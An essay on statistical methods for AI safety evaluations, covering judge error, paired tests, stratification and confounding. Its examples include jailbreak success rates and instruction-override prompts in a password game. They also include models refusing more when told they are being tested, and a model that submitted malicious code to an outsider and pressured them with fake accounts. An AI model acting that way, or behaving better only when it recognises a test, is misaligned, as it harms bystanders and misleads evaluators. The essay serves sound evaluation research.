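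This inconsistency was not visible in the raw agreement rates. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts on the advice responses 98.7 percent of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. The judge called nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often if it had assigned them at random in the same proportions. The translations came from Google Translate, and translation errors may explain some of the inconsistency.

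A second judge is a useful but limited check on a language effect. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared 1,448 pairs of answers, one written under an instruction to use English and the other under an instruction to use the language of a web page. The share of answers judged harmful was higher with the page's language under both judges, rising from 50.3 to 57.4 percent with GPT-4o and from 48.7 to 54.1 percent with GPT-5.5. With both judges, the share rose in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and fell in Swahili. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one judge. But both judges come from OpenAI and could share a weakness in Igbo or Swahili, which their agreement would not reveal.

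Researchers often do not compare model judges with human labels where that check is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only the judge's consistency, and eight did neither. Some of the 23 made the comparison only in the easiest language. One paper built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

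### Scanners that depend on their evaluator

Automated scanners make the problem easy to overlook because they run thousands of attacks and return a table of success rates. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (*When Scanners Lie*, 2026) studied Garak, a widely used open-source scanner whose built-in evaluators mostly use rules that search for words or patterns. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and scored the responses with both Garak's evaluators and a language model, Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

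To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Across the 22 unstable categories, the built-in evaluators agreed with it 72 percent of the time and Grok-4.1 89 percent. The built-in evaluators' agreement ranged from 2 to 100 percent depending on the category, and in four categories it was higher than Grok-4.1's. A ranking of a model's weaknesses by Garak's success rates could therefore reflect the evaluators' errors.

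Erez and colleagues report that success rates could be off by up to 33 points in either direction in the worst case, where every disagreement with the reference goes the same way. The reference matched one human annotator on 93 percent of 200 responses, with ten false alarms and four misses. Those responses average only eight for each of the 25 categories, far too few to show whether the reference is equally good in each.

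### What a human check must measure

A useful check estimates the TPR and FPR in each condition, with an interval for each. Neither overall agreement nor an average over conditions is enough. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, bilingual people checked 5 percent of the judge's verdicts, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.64. Kappa, like alpha, corrects agreement for chance but does not separate false alarms from misses.

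How the tester draws the sample also matters. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) checked 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in every language, and people agreed with the judges' labels about 94 percent of the time on average. This is more thorough than most checks, but a high agreement rate can be misleading if the tester uses the judge's labels to pick the sample. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and people confirm 94 percent of its verdicts in each group. The judge has caught 94 harmful responses but missed 54, which is 6 percent of the other 900, so its TPR is only 64 percent. The tester has to weight the two groups by their actual sizes before calculating the error rates.

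The annotators should read each response in its original language, without knowing the condition or the judge's verdict. At least two people should label some of the responses, because the correction treats human labels as correct. If the attack success rate allows several attempts per goal, the check should also cover whole sets of attempts, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of attempts.

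The number of labels depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For Systems A and B, with unlimited judged responses, the formulas from Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues imply the following numbers for estimating the difference to within 5 points:

| Method | Human labels per condition |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 1,300 |
| Human labels alone | about 770 |
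| PPI++ | about 490 |

A margin of 10 points requires a quarter as many labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but that example is unusually favorable. In it, the judge has the same error rates as on System B, and the measured rate of 30 percent equals the judge's false positive rate. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At System B's measured rate of 60 percent, 200 labels would produce an interval about 18 points wide.

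When harmful responses are rare, most of the labels should go to harmless ones, because a small error in the estimated false positive rate (FPR) can exceed the true rate of harmful responses. If people find no false alarms among 100 harmless responses, the FPR could still be as high as 3 percent. Ruling out an FPR above 1 percent takes about 300. A tester who cannot get that many labels in Bengali can still calculate how large a difference in FPR would explain the whole result. If the measured rates are 2 percent in English and 6 percent in Bengali, an FPR about 4 points higher in Bengali would explain the gap, and a check of 50 responses could easily miss a difference of that size.

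## Paired designs: running the same prompts under every condition

A comparison with equal numbers of attempts and an accurate judge can still be unfair if one condition gets harder prompts, as in the invented logs, where the operator added the reminder only to prompts on the riskiest topics. A paired design avoids this by sending the same prompts under both conditions and analyzing the difference for each prompt.

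Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, splits each score into parts. The score on prompt i under condition m is

μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_im,

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of the condition, δ_i is the difficulty of the prompt and γ_im is leftover noise. (Mandujano Reyes compares models, but the algebra is the same for conditions.) Subtracting one condition's score from the other's on the same prompt removes μ and δ_i, so only the difference between the conditions and some noise remain.

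Pairing cancels out only the difficulty that both conditions share. If the model easily refuses a prompt in English but not in Bengali, that difference stays in the comparison, as it should.

### The standard error of a paired difference

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended calculating it from the differences on individual questions. If d_i is the difference on prompt i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of prompts, then

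SE = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

Suppose that a tester sends 200 harmful prompts with the safety reminder and again without it, and draws one response each time:

| | Complies without reminder | Refuses without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with reminder | 30 | 12 |
| Refuses with reminder | 26 | 132 |

The model complies with 42 of the 200 prompts (21 percent) with the reminder and 56 (28 percent) without it. An analyst who treated these as results from two separate sets of prompts would calculate a standard error for the difference of √[(0.21 × 0.79 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 200], or 4.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 7-point drop would run from −1.4 to 15.4 points. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the reminder had no effect, would be 0.10.

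In the paired analysis, d_i is 1 for the 26 prompts on which the reminder helped, −1 for the 12 on which it hurt and 0 for the other 162. The formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from 1.0 to 13.0. The unpaired calculation is less precise because it ignores the covariance in

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Here the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of about 0.5, which halves the variance. An unpaired study would need about 400 prompts in each condition to be equally precise.

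McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 38 prompts whose verdict changed. If the reminder did nothing, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 12 would then be 0.034, so the paired test provides evidence of an effect where the unpaired test did not.

The 162 unchanged prompts affect the size of the drop but not this p-value. If the tester had used 2,000 prompts and the same 38 had changed, the p-value would still be 0.034, but the drop would be only 0.7 points. A study should therefore report the difference and its interval along with the test result.

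Pairing helps less when the two sets of scores are weakly correlated. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing, before any correction for multiple tests. Pairing would probably help more when comparing a single model under two settings, because the model is more likely to fail on the same prompts both times.

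Randomness in the responses also limits how much precision pairing adds. If a model complies with every prompt exactly half the time under both conditions, half the pairs will differ even though the condition has no effect, and pairing adds no precision. Averaging several responses per prompt under each condition reduces this randomness. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging cut the paired standard error to between a quarter and a half of its previous size. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averages, but the standard error formula does.

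### Several conditions and small samples

William Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to k conditions. Let C_j be the number of prompts that the model complies with under condition j, R_i the number of conditions under which it complies with prompt i, and T the total number of compliant responses. Then

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC_j² − T²) / (kT − ΣR_i²).

If the conditions have no effect, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Prompts with the same verdict under every condition again do not affect Q. For the reminder, Q is (26 − 12)² / 38 = 5.16, which gives a p-value of 0.023. This is also the large-sample version of McNemar's statistic.

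A large Q indicates that at least one condition differs from the others, but not which one. To find out, researchers need to compare pairs of conditions with separate McNemar tests and correct for the number of tests, for example with Holm's method. Mandujano Reyes compared the six models with the Friedman test, which is equivalent to Cochran's Q when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for an analysis that ignored which question each score came from.

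With few prompts, the result depends on a handful of changed verdicts. If five verdicts change, all in the same direction, the exact McNemar p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. At least six verdicts, or 20 percent of a 30-prompt test, must change before the p-value can fall below 0.05. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the less conservative mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. It gives 0.031 for the five changes and 0.024 for the 200-prompt example.

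Arawjo also developed evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. To choose the package's intervals, Arawjo simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and measured coverage, the share of 95 percent intervals that contain the true value. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the prompts and recalculates the difference. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case, and on paired pass-or-fail data no bootstrap method reached 95 percent coverage even with 100 items.

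If each of 30 prompts gets the same verdict under both conditions, the bootstrap fails, because every resample shows a difference of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price that in effect adds one imaginary change in each direction. It gives an interval from −8.7 to 8.7 points for the 30 prompts. For the 200-prompt example, the interval is 0.9 to 13.0, almost the same as before. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

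### Missing answers and changing models

Even with identical prompts, responses may be missing or incomplete more often under one condition, for instance because they hit a length limit or the service returns an error. Dropping the affected pairs keeps the remaining ones matched, but it can bias the result because full answers to harmful requests tend to be longer than refusals. Suppose 14 of the 26 responses that complied only without the reminder hit the length limit, and the tester dropped those prompts. That would leave 12 changes in each direction, so losing 7 percent of the prompts would reduce the measured effect to zero. Models that reason before answering are especially prone to this problem, because they can use up the limit before they answer.

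The tester should report the number of incomplete responses in each condition and calculate the difference between conditions twice, once counting incomplete responses as compliant under the first condition and as refusals under the second, and once the other way around. If the reminder looks helpful both times, incomplete responses cannot explain the result.

A provider may also update a model during the study. If the tester runs every prompt with the reminder in one week and without it in the next, the difference within every pair includes the effect of any update in between, and adding prompts doesn't remove it. Running the conditions in random order spreads that effect across both. A tester can also run the baseline twice, at the start and end of the study. If the model's compliance rate is 7 points higher the second time, a 7-point effect of the reminder is not convincing. *A Calibrated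 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines a paired design with a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

A model may refuse more often because it recognizes that someone is testing it. If one condition makes the test easier to recognize, the effect of recognition will look like an effect of the condition, and pairing the prompts will not separate the two.

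Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how models respond when a note tells them about the test. They used 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and ran each prompt with five different texts placed before it. The baseline text said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the other four added a note. Four open models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and the Indian model Sarvam-M) answered every prompt once in every language with every text, giving 47,880 responses. Garg and colleagues set the temperature to zero and switched off reasoning where a model offered it.

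The table gives the average change in refusals from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Content of the note | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and a safety team reviews them for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag labels the session as a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
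| This is a formal safety evaluation, and unsafe responses count as failures | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit test note raised refusals of harmful prompts in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was significant in 23 of them by McNemar's test after Holm's correction. The strongest case was Qwen3 in Kannada, where the model newly refused 50 prompts and newly accepted none. The exception was Gemma in Telugu, where the model newly refused nine prompts and newly accepted four. Gemma refused 91.5 percent of the harmful Telugu prompts at baseline, so there was little room for an increase.

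Pairing mattered in the closer comparisons. With Qwen2.5 in Kannada, changing the note from ordinary logging to safety-team review raised refusals from 65.3 to 75.4 percent. Treating these as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 24 tests. The exact McNemar test instead compares each prompt with itself under the two notes. Because 26 prompts changed to refusal and six changed away from it, that test gives a p-value of about 0.0005, or 0.012 after Holm's correction.

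These results don't fully isolate test recognition. The explicit note tells the model both that it is being tested and which responses count as failures, so it may work partly as a safety instruction. Garg and colleagues' two logging notes allow a better comparison, since neither mentions a test. The note about safety-team review raised refusals by 4.6 points more than the note about ordinary logging did (95 percent interval, 3.6 to 5.7). But the review note also mentions usage policies, and a reminder about policies might have had the same effect without any review.

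The experiment also shows only what models do when a note tells them about the test, not how often they recognize a test without being told. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in English that found models' stated awareness of being evaluated had little effect on their behavior.

The test note also changed the comparison between languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused, with the five Indic languages averaged.

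| | English, baseline | Indic, baseline | English, test note | Indic, test note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 71.9 | 83.1 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 | 80.9 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 79.1 | 89.4 | 90.3 |

The gap between English and the Indic languages narrowed for all four models when the test note was added. For Qwen3, English's lead fell from 12.5 points at baseline to 3.1 with the note. For Qwen2.5, English went from 6.5 points ahead to 2.1 points behind. Some narrowing is expected when rates approach 100 percent. Still, a researcher whose prompts obviously came from a safety test could conclude that these two models are about equally safe in English and the Indic languages, when they are noticeably less safe in the Indic languages on requests that don't look like tests.

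Truncated responses could explain part of the result for Qwen2.5. It hit the length limit on 12 to 22 percent of harmful prompts in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, the three languages in which the test note affected it most, but never in English. The judge scored truncated responses like any others. But truncation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the note raised Qwen3's refusals by 19 points in Bengali, where only 1.5 percent of responses were truncated.

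Garg and colleagues also checked their main judge, Gemma 4, by having GPT-6 Luna score a subset of 7,200 responses. On this subset, the explicit note raised refusals by 16.2 points according to Gemma 4 and by 13.7 according to GPT-6 Luna. The effect of ordinary logging was less certain, at 2.9 points with Gemma 4 and 0.7 with GPT-6 Luna, and the interval for the GPT-6 Luna estimate included zero. The intervals for both judges come from a bootstrap over only 30 harmful prompts, so they may be too narrow.

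Native speakers reviewed 320 of the main judge's verdicts in each Indic language. In Telugu they disagreed with 68, and all 68 times the judge had recorded a refusal where the reviewer saw compliance. The Telugu refusal rates are probably too high. The measured effect of the test note in Telugu would also be wrong if the judge made this mistake more often with some notes than with others.

### When newer models attack less

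Test recognition is harder to deal with in comparisons between models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

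*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 percent and 0 percent of runs, respectively.

The later models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

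An invented example shows why the attack rates alone cannot answer the question. In all three rows, the stated share of runs in which the model recognizes the test is an assumption.

| | Recognizes the test | Attacks if it recognizes the test | Attacks if it does not | Measured attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 0% | 60% | 59% |
| Newer model, better only at recognizing tests | 90% | 0% | 60% | 6% |
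| Newer model, actually safer | 90% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Both versions of the newer model have the same measured attack rate, but in real use, with no test to recognize, the first would attack ten times as often as the second. Recognizing the test is a mediator here, so the measured drop is a real effect of the new model on behavior in this test. That effect may not carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

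An analyst might compare only the runs in which neither model mentioned a test. In the invented example, that would discard 90 percent of the newer model's runs, and the remaining runs might come from unusually realistic scenarios. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterward what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate during the task could lie between the two figures or outside them.

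A model that recognizes a simulation may instead attack more freely because it thinks its target is fake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs, but its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. Its attack rate in a real network could therefore be lower.

The comparison also had missing data. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted delivery in 8 percent of runs, but 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's context limit before the scenario finished. Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate of unsanctioned actions could have been higher in longer runs.

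Another experiment varied only what a model knew. Each run restarted a simulation of the original incident from the same point, with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. As the information accumulated, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions, so a lack of information about the target does not explain its behavior. Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but its reasoning suggested that it may have suspected an alignment test there too, which makes the experiment less informative about that model.

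A more direct experiment would be to tell Mythos 5, in half of the runs of each scenario, that it is taking an alignment test. If its attack rate fell from 60 percent to nearly zero in those runs, recognizing the test could by itself explain a drop as large as the one seen in the later models. If the rate barely moved, that explanation would be less likely, although the later models might still respond more strongly to recognizing a test than Mythos 5 does.

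## Stratification and adjustment when the compared cases differ

A paired design works only if the tester decides which prompts go to which condition. In logs of real attacks, attackers choose their prompts and operators choose which services to protect, so the cases under each condition may differ from the start. Comparisons between released models have the same problem, because nobody can change a model's vendor while keeping its size, release date and training the same. The analyst can still compare similar cases and combine the results.

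### A defense that looks worse overall and better in every group

Suppose an operator logs 800 attacks, 400 on services with a defense and 400 on services without it. An analyst sorts the prompts by whether they are easy or hard for the model to refuse.

| Prompts | Successes with the defense | Successes without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to refuse | 5 of 100 (5%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | −5 |
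| Hard to refuse | 120 of 300 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | −10 |
| All | 125 of 400 (31%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | +11 |

The defense lowers the success rate in both groups, but attacks still succeed more often overall on the defended services. Three quarters of the attacks on those services used hard prompts, compared with one quarter elsewhere, perhaps because the operator put the defense where attacks were worst. Without the defense, that harder mix would have succeeded 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 percent of the time, 20 points more often than attacks on the other services. The defense lowered the rate by about 9 points, which was too little to offset that difference. The 95 percent interval for the overall difference runs from 5 to 17 points, so a significance test would support the wrong conclusion that the defense makes attacks more successful.

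This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) notes that Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900. It also cites a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments, with 350 patients each, in which the treatment with the higher overall success rate did worse once the researchers accounted for stone size.

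A reversal can occur only if the mix of cases differs between the conditions. If the mix is the same, the overall difference is an average of the differences within the groups, so it must lie between them. A paired design uses the same cases in both conditions, so it cannot produce Simpson's paradox, though its overall result can hide a group in which the condition does harm.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, describe their results as Simpson's paradox. They trained three open models to show less gender bias and tested them before and after on multiple-choice questions about nine social attributes. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute. But half of the questions gave too little information for an answer, and on those, accuracy for physical appearance fell in all three models. Overall accuracy for that attribute still rose because a gain on the other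 half of the questions outweighed the loss. The questions were the same before and after training, so this was not a reversal. Splitting the results was still useful because it revealed harm that the average hid.

### Standardizing to the same mix

Standardization applies the success rates from each condition to one common mix of prompts. The log contains 400 easy and 400 hard prompts in total, so each difficulty level gets a weight of one half. The standardized rate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 percent with the defense and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 percent without it. The estimated effect is a drop of 7.5 percentage points.

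The general version is the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s:

P(Y = 1 | do(D = d)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | D = d, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

Y is the outcome, D the condition and Z the group. The notation do(D = d) means that someone sets the condition to d, as in an experiment, rather than observing cases where it was d. A back-door path is a chain of influences that links the condition to the outcome through something that affects the condition. The formula gives the causal effect if Z blocks every such path and contains nothing that the condition changes.

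Each group must also contain cases under both conditions. The safety-reminder logs in the first section do not meet this requirement, because no topic appears both with and without the reminder.

The mix of prompts is part of the estimand. If 90 percent of future attacks use easy prompts, the defense will lower the success rate by 5.5 points. For the mix that the defended services received, the drop is 8.75 points. Reporting the effect in each group lets readers calculate the effect for their own mix.

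Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published another way of combining groups in 1959. For a difference in rates, the Mantel-Haenszel estimate weights each group's difference by

n₁ × n₀ / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases with and without the defense. Both weights here are 100 × 300 / 400 = 75, so the estimate is again −7.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −13.8 to −1.2. The two methods usually disagree when the groups are less symmetrical. A group with 390 defended cases and only 10 undefended ones would get a weight of just 9.75, because it says little about the difference. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate therefore remains fairly stable with many small groups, but its weights reflect the sample and not any particular population of attacks. Stratified Cox models apply a similar idea to the number of attempts before a failure.

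Whether to adjust for prompt difficulty depends on why the mix differed. The same table could arise if the operator had assigned the defense at random and attackers who ran into it switched to harder prompts. Prompt difficulty would then be a mediator, and the rise from 20 to 31 percent would be the defense's total effect, including the attackers' reaction.

When unrecorded preferences affect both which model users choose and how they rate its output, a small experiment can be more useful than a large log of those ratings. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* proposes that the operator assign models at random for a small number of users, to learn how people rate a given output for a given prompt, and replay stored prompts through every model to see what each would have written. Together, these are enough to estimate each model's average rating, and the log only makes the estimate more precise.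 The proof covers single exchanges, so it would not apply to an attacker who adapts to earlier refusals.

### Attacks that players chose

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) applied back-door adjustment to attacks from a public game. In Gandalf, which the security company Lakera runs, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and each level has a different defense. For about five weeks in late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three chatbot setups (open conversation, summarizing text or discussing only wizards). They also randomized the order of three middle levels. About 15,400 players submitted nearly 280,000 prompts.

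Players still chose their own attacks. Someone facing a strong defense may give up on direct requests and try something more inventive, so inventive attacks could have a low success rate merely because players save them for the hardest levels. Pfister and colleagues sorted the prompts into nine categories and estimated an "interventional" success rate for each one:

E[Y | setup = s, do(category = a)].

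This is the expected success rate if every attacker in setup s had to use category a against a random combination of level and model. The calculation uses the back-door formula, with each combination as a group.

After adjustment, prompts that told the model to disregard its instructions succeeded about 20 percent of the time in open conversation and 50 percent in the summarization setup. The difference is plausible because a summarizer is supposed to treat the player's text as material to summarize, which an attacker has to overcome first. Pfister and colleagues did not report unadjusted rates, so the size of the correction is unclear, but they released the data needed to calculate it.

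Their causal diagram leaves out the player's skill. Skilled players may both prefer certain attacks and carry them out better, which would make those attacks look more effective than they are. The data were also too sparse for a full adjustment, so the researchers dropped the hardest level and, for one rare category, adjusted for the level but not the model.

The analysis also covers only the last prompt that each player sent at a level. A player who finds the password moves on, so 20 failures followed by a success count as a single success. In open conversation with GPT-3.5, players who beat a defense that filtered certain words needed 21 prompts on average. If a player fails ten times with one kind of attack and then succeeds with another, the analysis omits all ten failures. The adjusted rates are therefore poor estimates of the chance that a single prompt works.

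### What to leave unadjusted

Adjusting for more variables can make a comparison worse, for example when one of them is a mediator, a variable through which the defense affects the outcome. Response length can be a mediator. In the Gandalf study, a long defensive prompt shortened GPT-4's typical reply to harmless requests by about 15 percent. If a defense also prevents harm by making answers shorter and less detailed, comparing only responses of equal length would remove that benefit from the estimate. Adjusting for reasoning length causes the same problem in comparisons of reasoning settings.

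Comparing languages only on the prompts that the model understood can bias the comparison, because understanding is a collider that depends on both the language and the prompt. Suppose a test contains 100 plain and 100 convoluted prompts. The model understands all of them in English, but only the plain ones and 20 of the convoluted ones in Bengali. Of the prompts it understands in either language, it complies with 10 percent of the plain ones and 50 percent of the convoluted ones.

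| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts understood | 100 | 100 |
| Convoluted prompts understood | 100 | 20 |
| Compliant responses | 60 | 20 |
| Compliance among understood prompts | 30% | 17% |

Bengali appears 13 points safer, although the model treats any prompt it understands the same way in both languages. The filter removed most of the convoluted prompts from the Bengali sample and none from the English one. Comparing only the 120 prompts understood in both languages would give 17 percent for each language, but that result would describe an unusually plain set of prompts.

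*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests how well language models avoid statistical mistakes, includes this kind of error under its usual name, Berkson's paradox. Randomization doesn't prevent the error if selection happens afterward. Gandalf players had to pass an earlier level to reach the middle ones. In open conversation, 38 percent of players failed that earlier level against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 20 percent against GPT-4, so those who went on to face GPT-4o-mini were probably more skilled on average. Pfister and colleagues therefore compare models at the middle levels only by the security that each defense adds to the earlier level.

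The likely direction of the bias can still be informative. At the level that filtered certain words, 66 percent of attackers failed against GPT-4o-mini and 43 percent failed against GPT-4. If GPT-4o-mini faced the more skilled attackers, selection would have narrowed this gap, so selection is unlikely to explain it.

### Different released models

The mix of attacks can distort comparisons between models, just as the mix of prompts did in the invented log. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It used four kinds of attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, which was added later, it used only two of them, a repeated search for a prompt that works and a single persuasive rewording. Fixed templates, which almost never succeeded, made up 70 percent of the attempts on Opus 4.8.

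| Successful attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks used on the model | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| The two shared attacks | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Repeated search | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 7.6% |

Pooling all the attacks would make Fable 5.1 look four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. On the shared attacks, the ratio is 1.4, and almost all of that gap comes from persuasion. Franco therefore bases the comparisons between all three models on the shared attacks.

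The attacking model also differed between targets. A newer open model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, while an older one wrote all the attacks on the other two. Because no target faced both attackers, adjustment cannot separate the effect of a weaker target from that of a stronger attacker. Franco notes that rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

Franco also calculated success rates for only the attempts that drew a response. This raised the rate for repeated search from 8.5 to 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and from 5.0 to 9.7 percent for Fable 5. Franco concluded that Fable 5 did better under search largely because it declined to answer more often. But declining to answer is one way for a model to be safe, so this filter removes part of the difference that the comparison should measure. The filter also leaves the two models with different sets of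 prompts, because Opus 4.8 responded to 91 percent of the shared attacks and Fable 5 to 56 percent. If Fable 5 declined the most obviously harmful prompts, the ones it answered were harder cases. The nearly equal rates therefore don't show that the two models are equally easy to break on the same prompt.

Models from different vendors also differ in training data, size and general capability. If more capable models were always safer, a vendor's good safety score might only reflect its model's capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with two measures of safety, first on 21 models from 2024 and 2025 and then on about 40. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model is always the safer one, and −1 that it is always the less safe one.

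| Measure of safety | 21 models | About 40 models | Average within vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Resists attacks that seek harmful answers | +0.08 | +0.34 | +0.26 |

The more capable models tended to be slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95 percent interval for the +0.34 estimate runs from +0.03 to +0.60. Models of similar capability from different vendors often had different safety scores. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

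Correlations from a handful of models are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks on seven models, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also reports a correlation of −0.64 on seven models, between model size and attack success, with a p-value of 0.12. In that study, attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 18 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so something other than size clearly affects attack success.

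Comparing within models and languages can remove a misleading correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, higher scores on a knowledge test went with lower attack success (r = −0.47). Subtracting each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation close to zero (r = −0.03). Most of the original correlation therefore came from average differences between models or between languages, which differ in much besides capability.

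The judge can also create a link between capability and safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe. Adjusting for capability would not correct these errors.

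It also would not account for safeguards outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved perfect safety scores entirely because filters blocked the prompts before the models received them. Those scores are relevant to a customer choosing between the two services, but they can't be used to judge the models' own training. The customer also has no reason to adjust for capability, since it comes with the model. A researcher asking whether one vendor's safety training works better needs to separate its effect from that of capability, and the best evidence would come from applying each vendor's training to the same starting model.

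### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst can adjust only for recorded confounders. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so a hidden factor could explain the whole association only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

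In the invented log, the adjusted success rate with the defense is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75 times the rate without it. Suppose that the log didn't record the attackers' skill, and that skilled attackers succeed three times as often as novices. A useless defense would produce the same ratio of 0.75 if skilled attackers made up half of the undefended cases but only a quarter of the defended ones:

(0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

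If the operator put the defense on the services that attracted the worst attacks, skilled attackers were probably more common on those services. They would make the defense look less effective than it is, so the true drop may be larger than the estimated 7.5 points.

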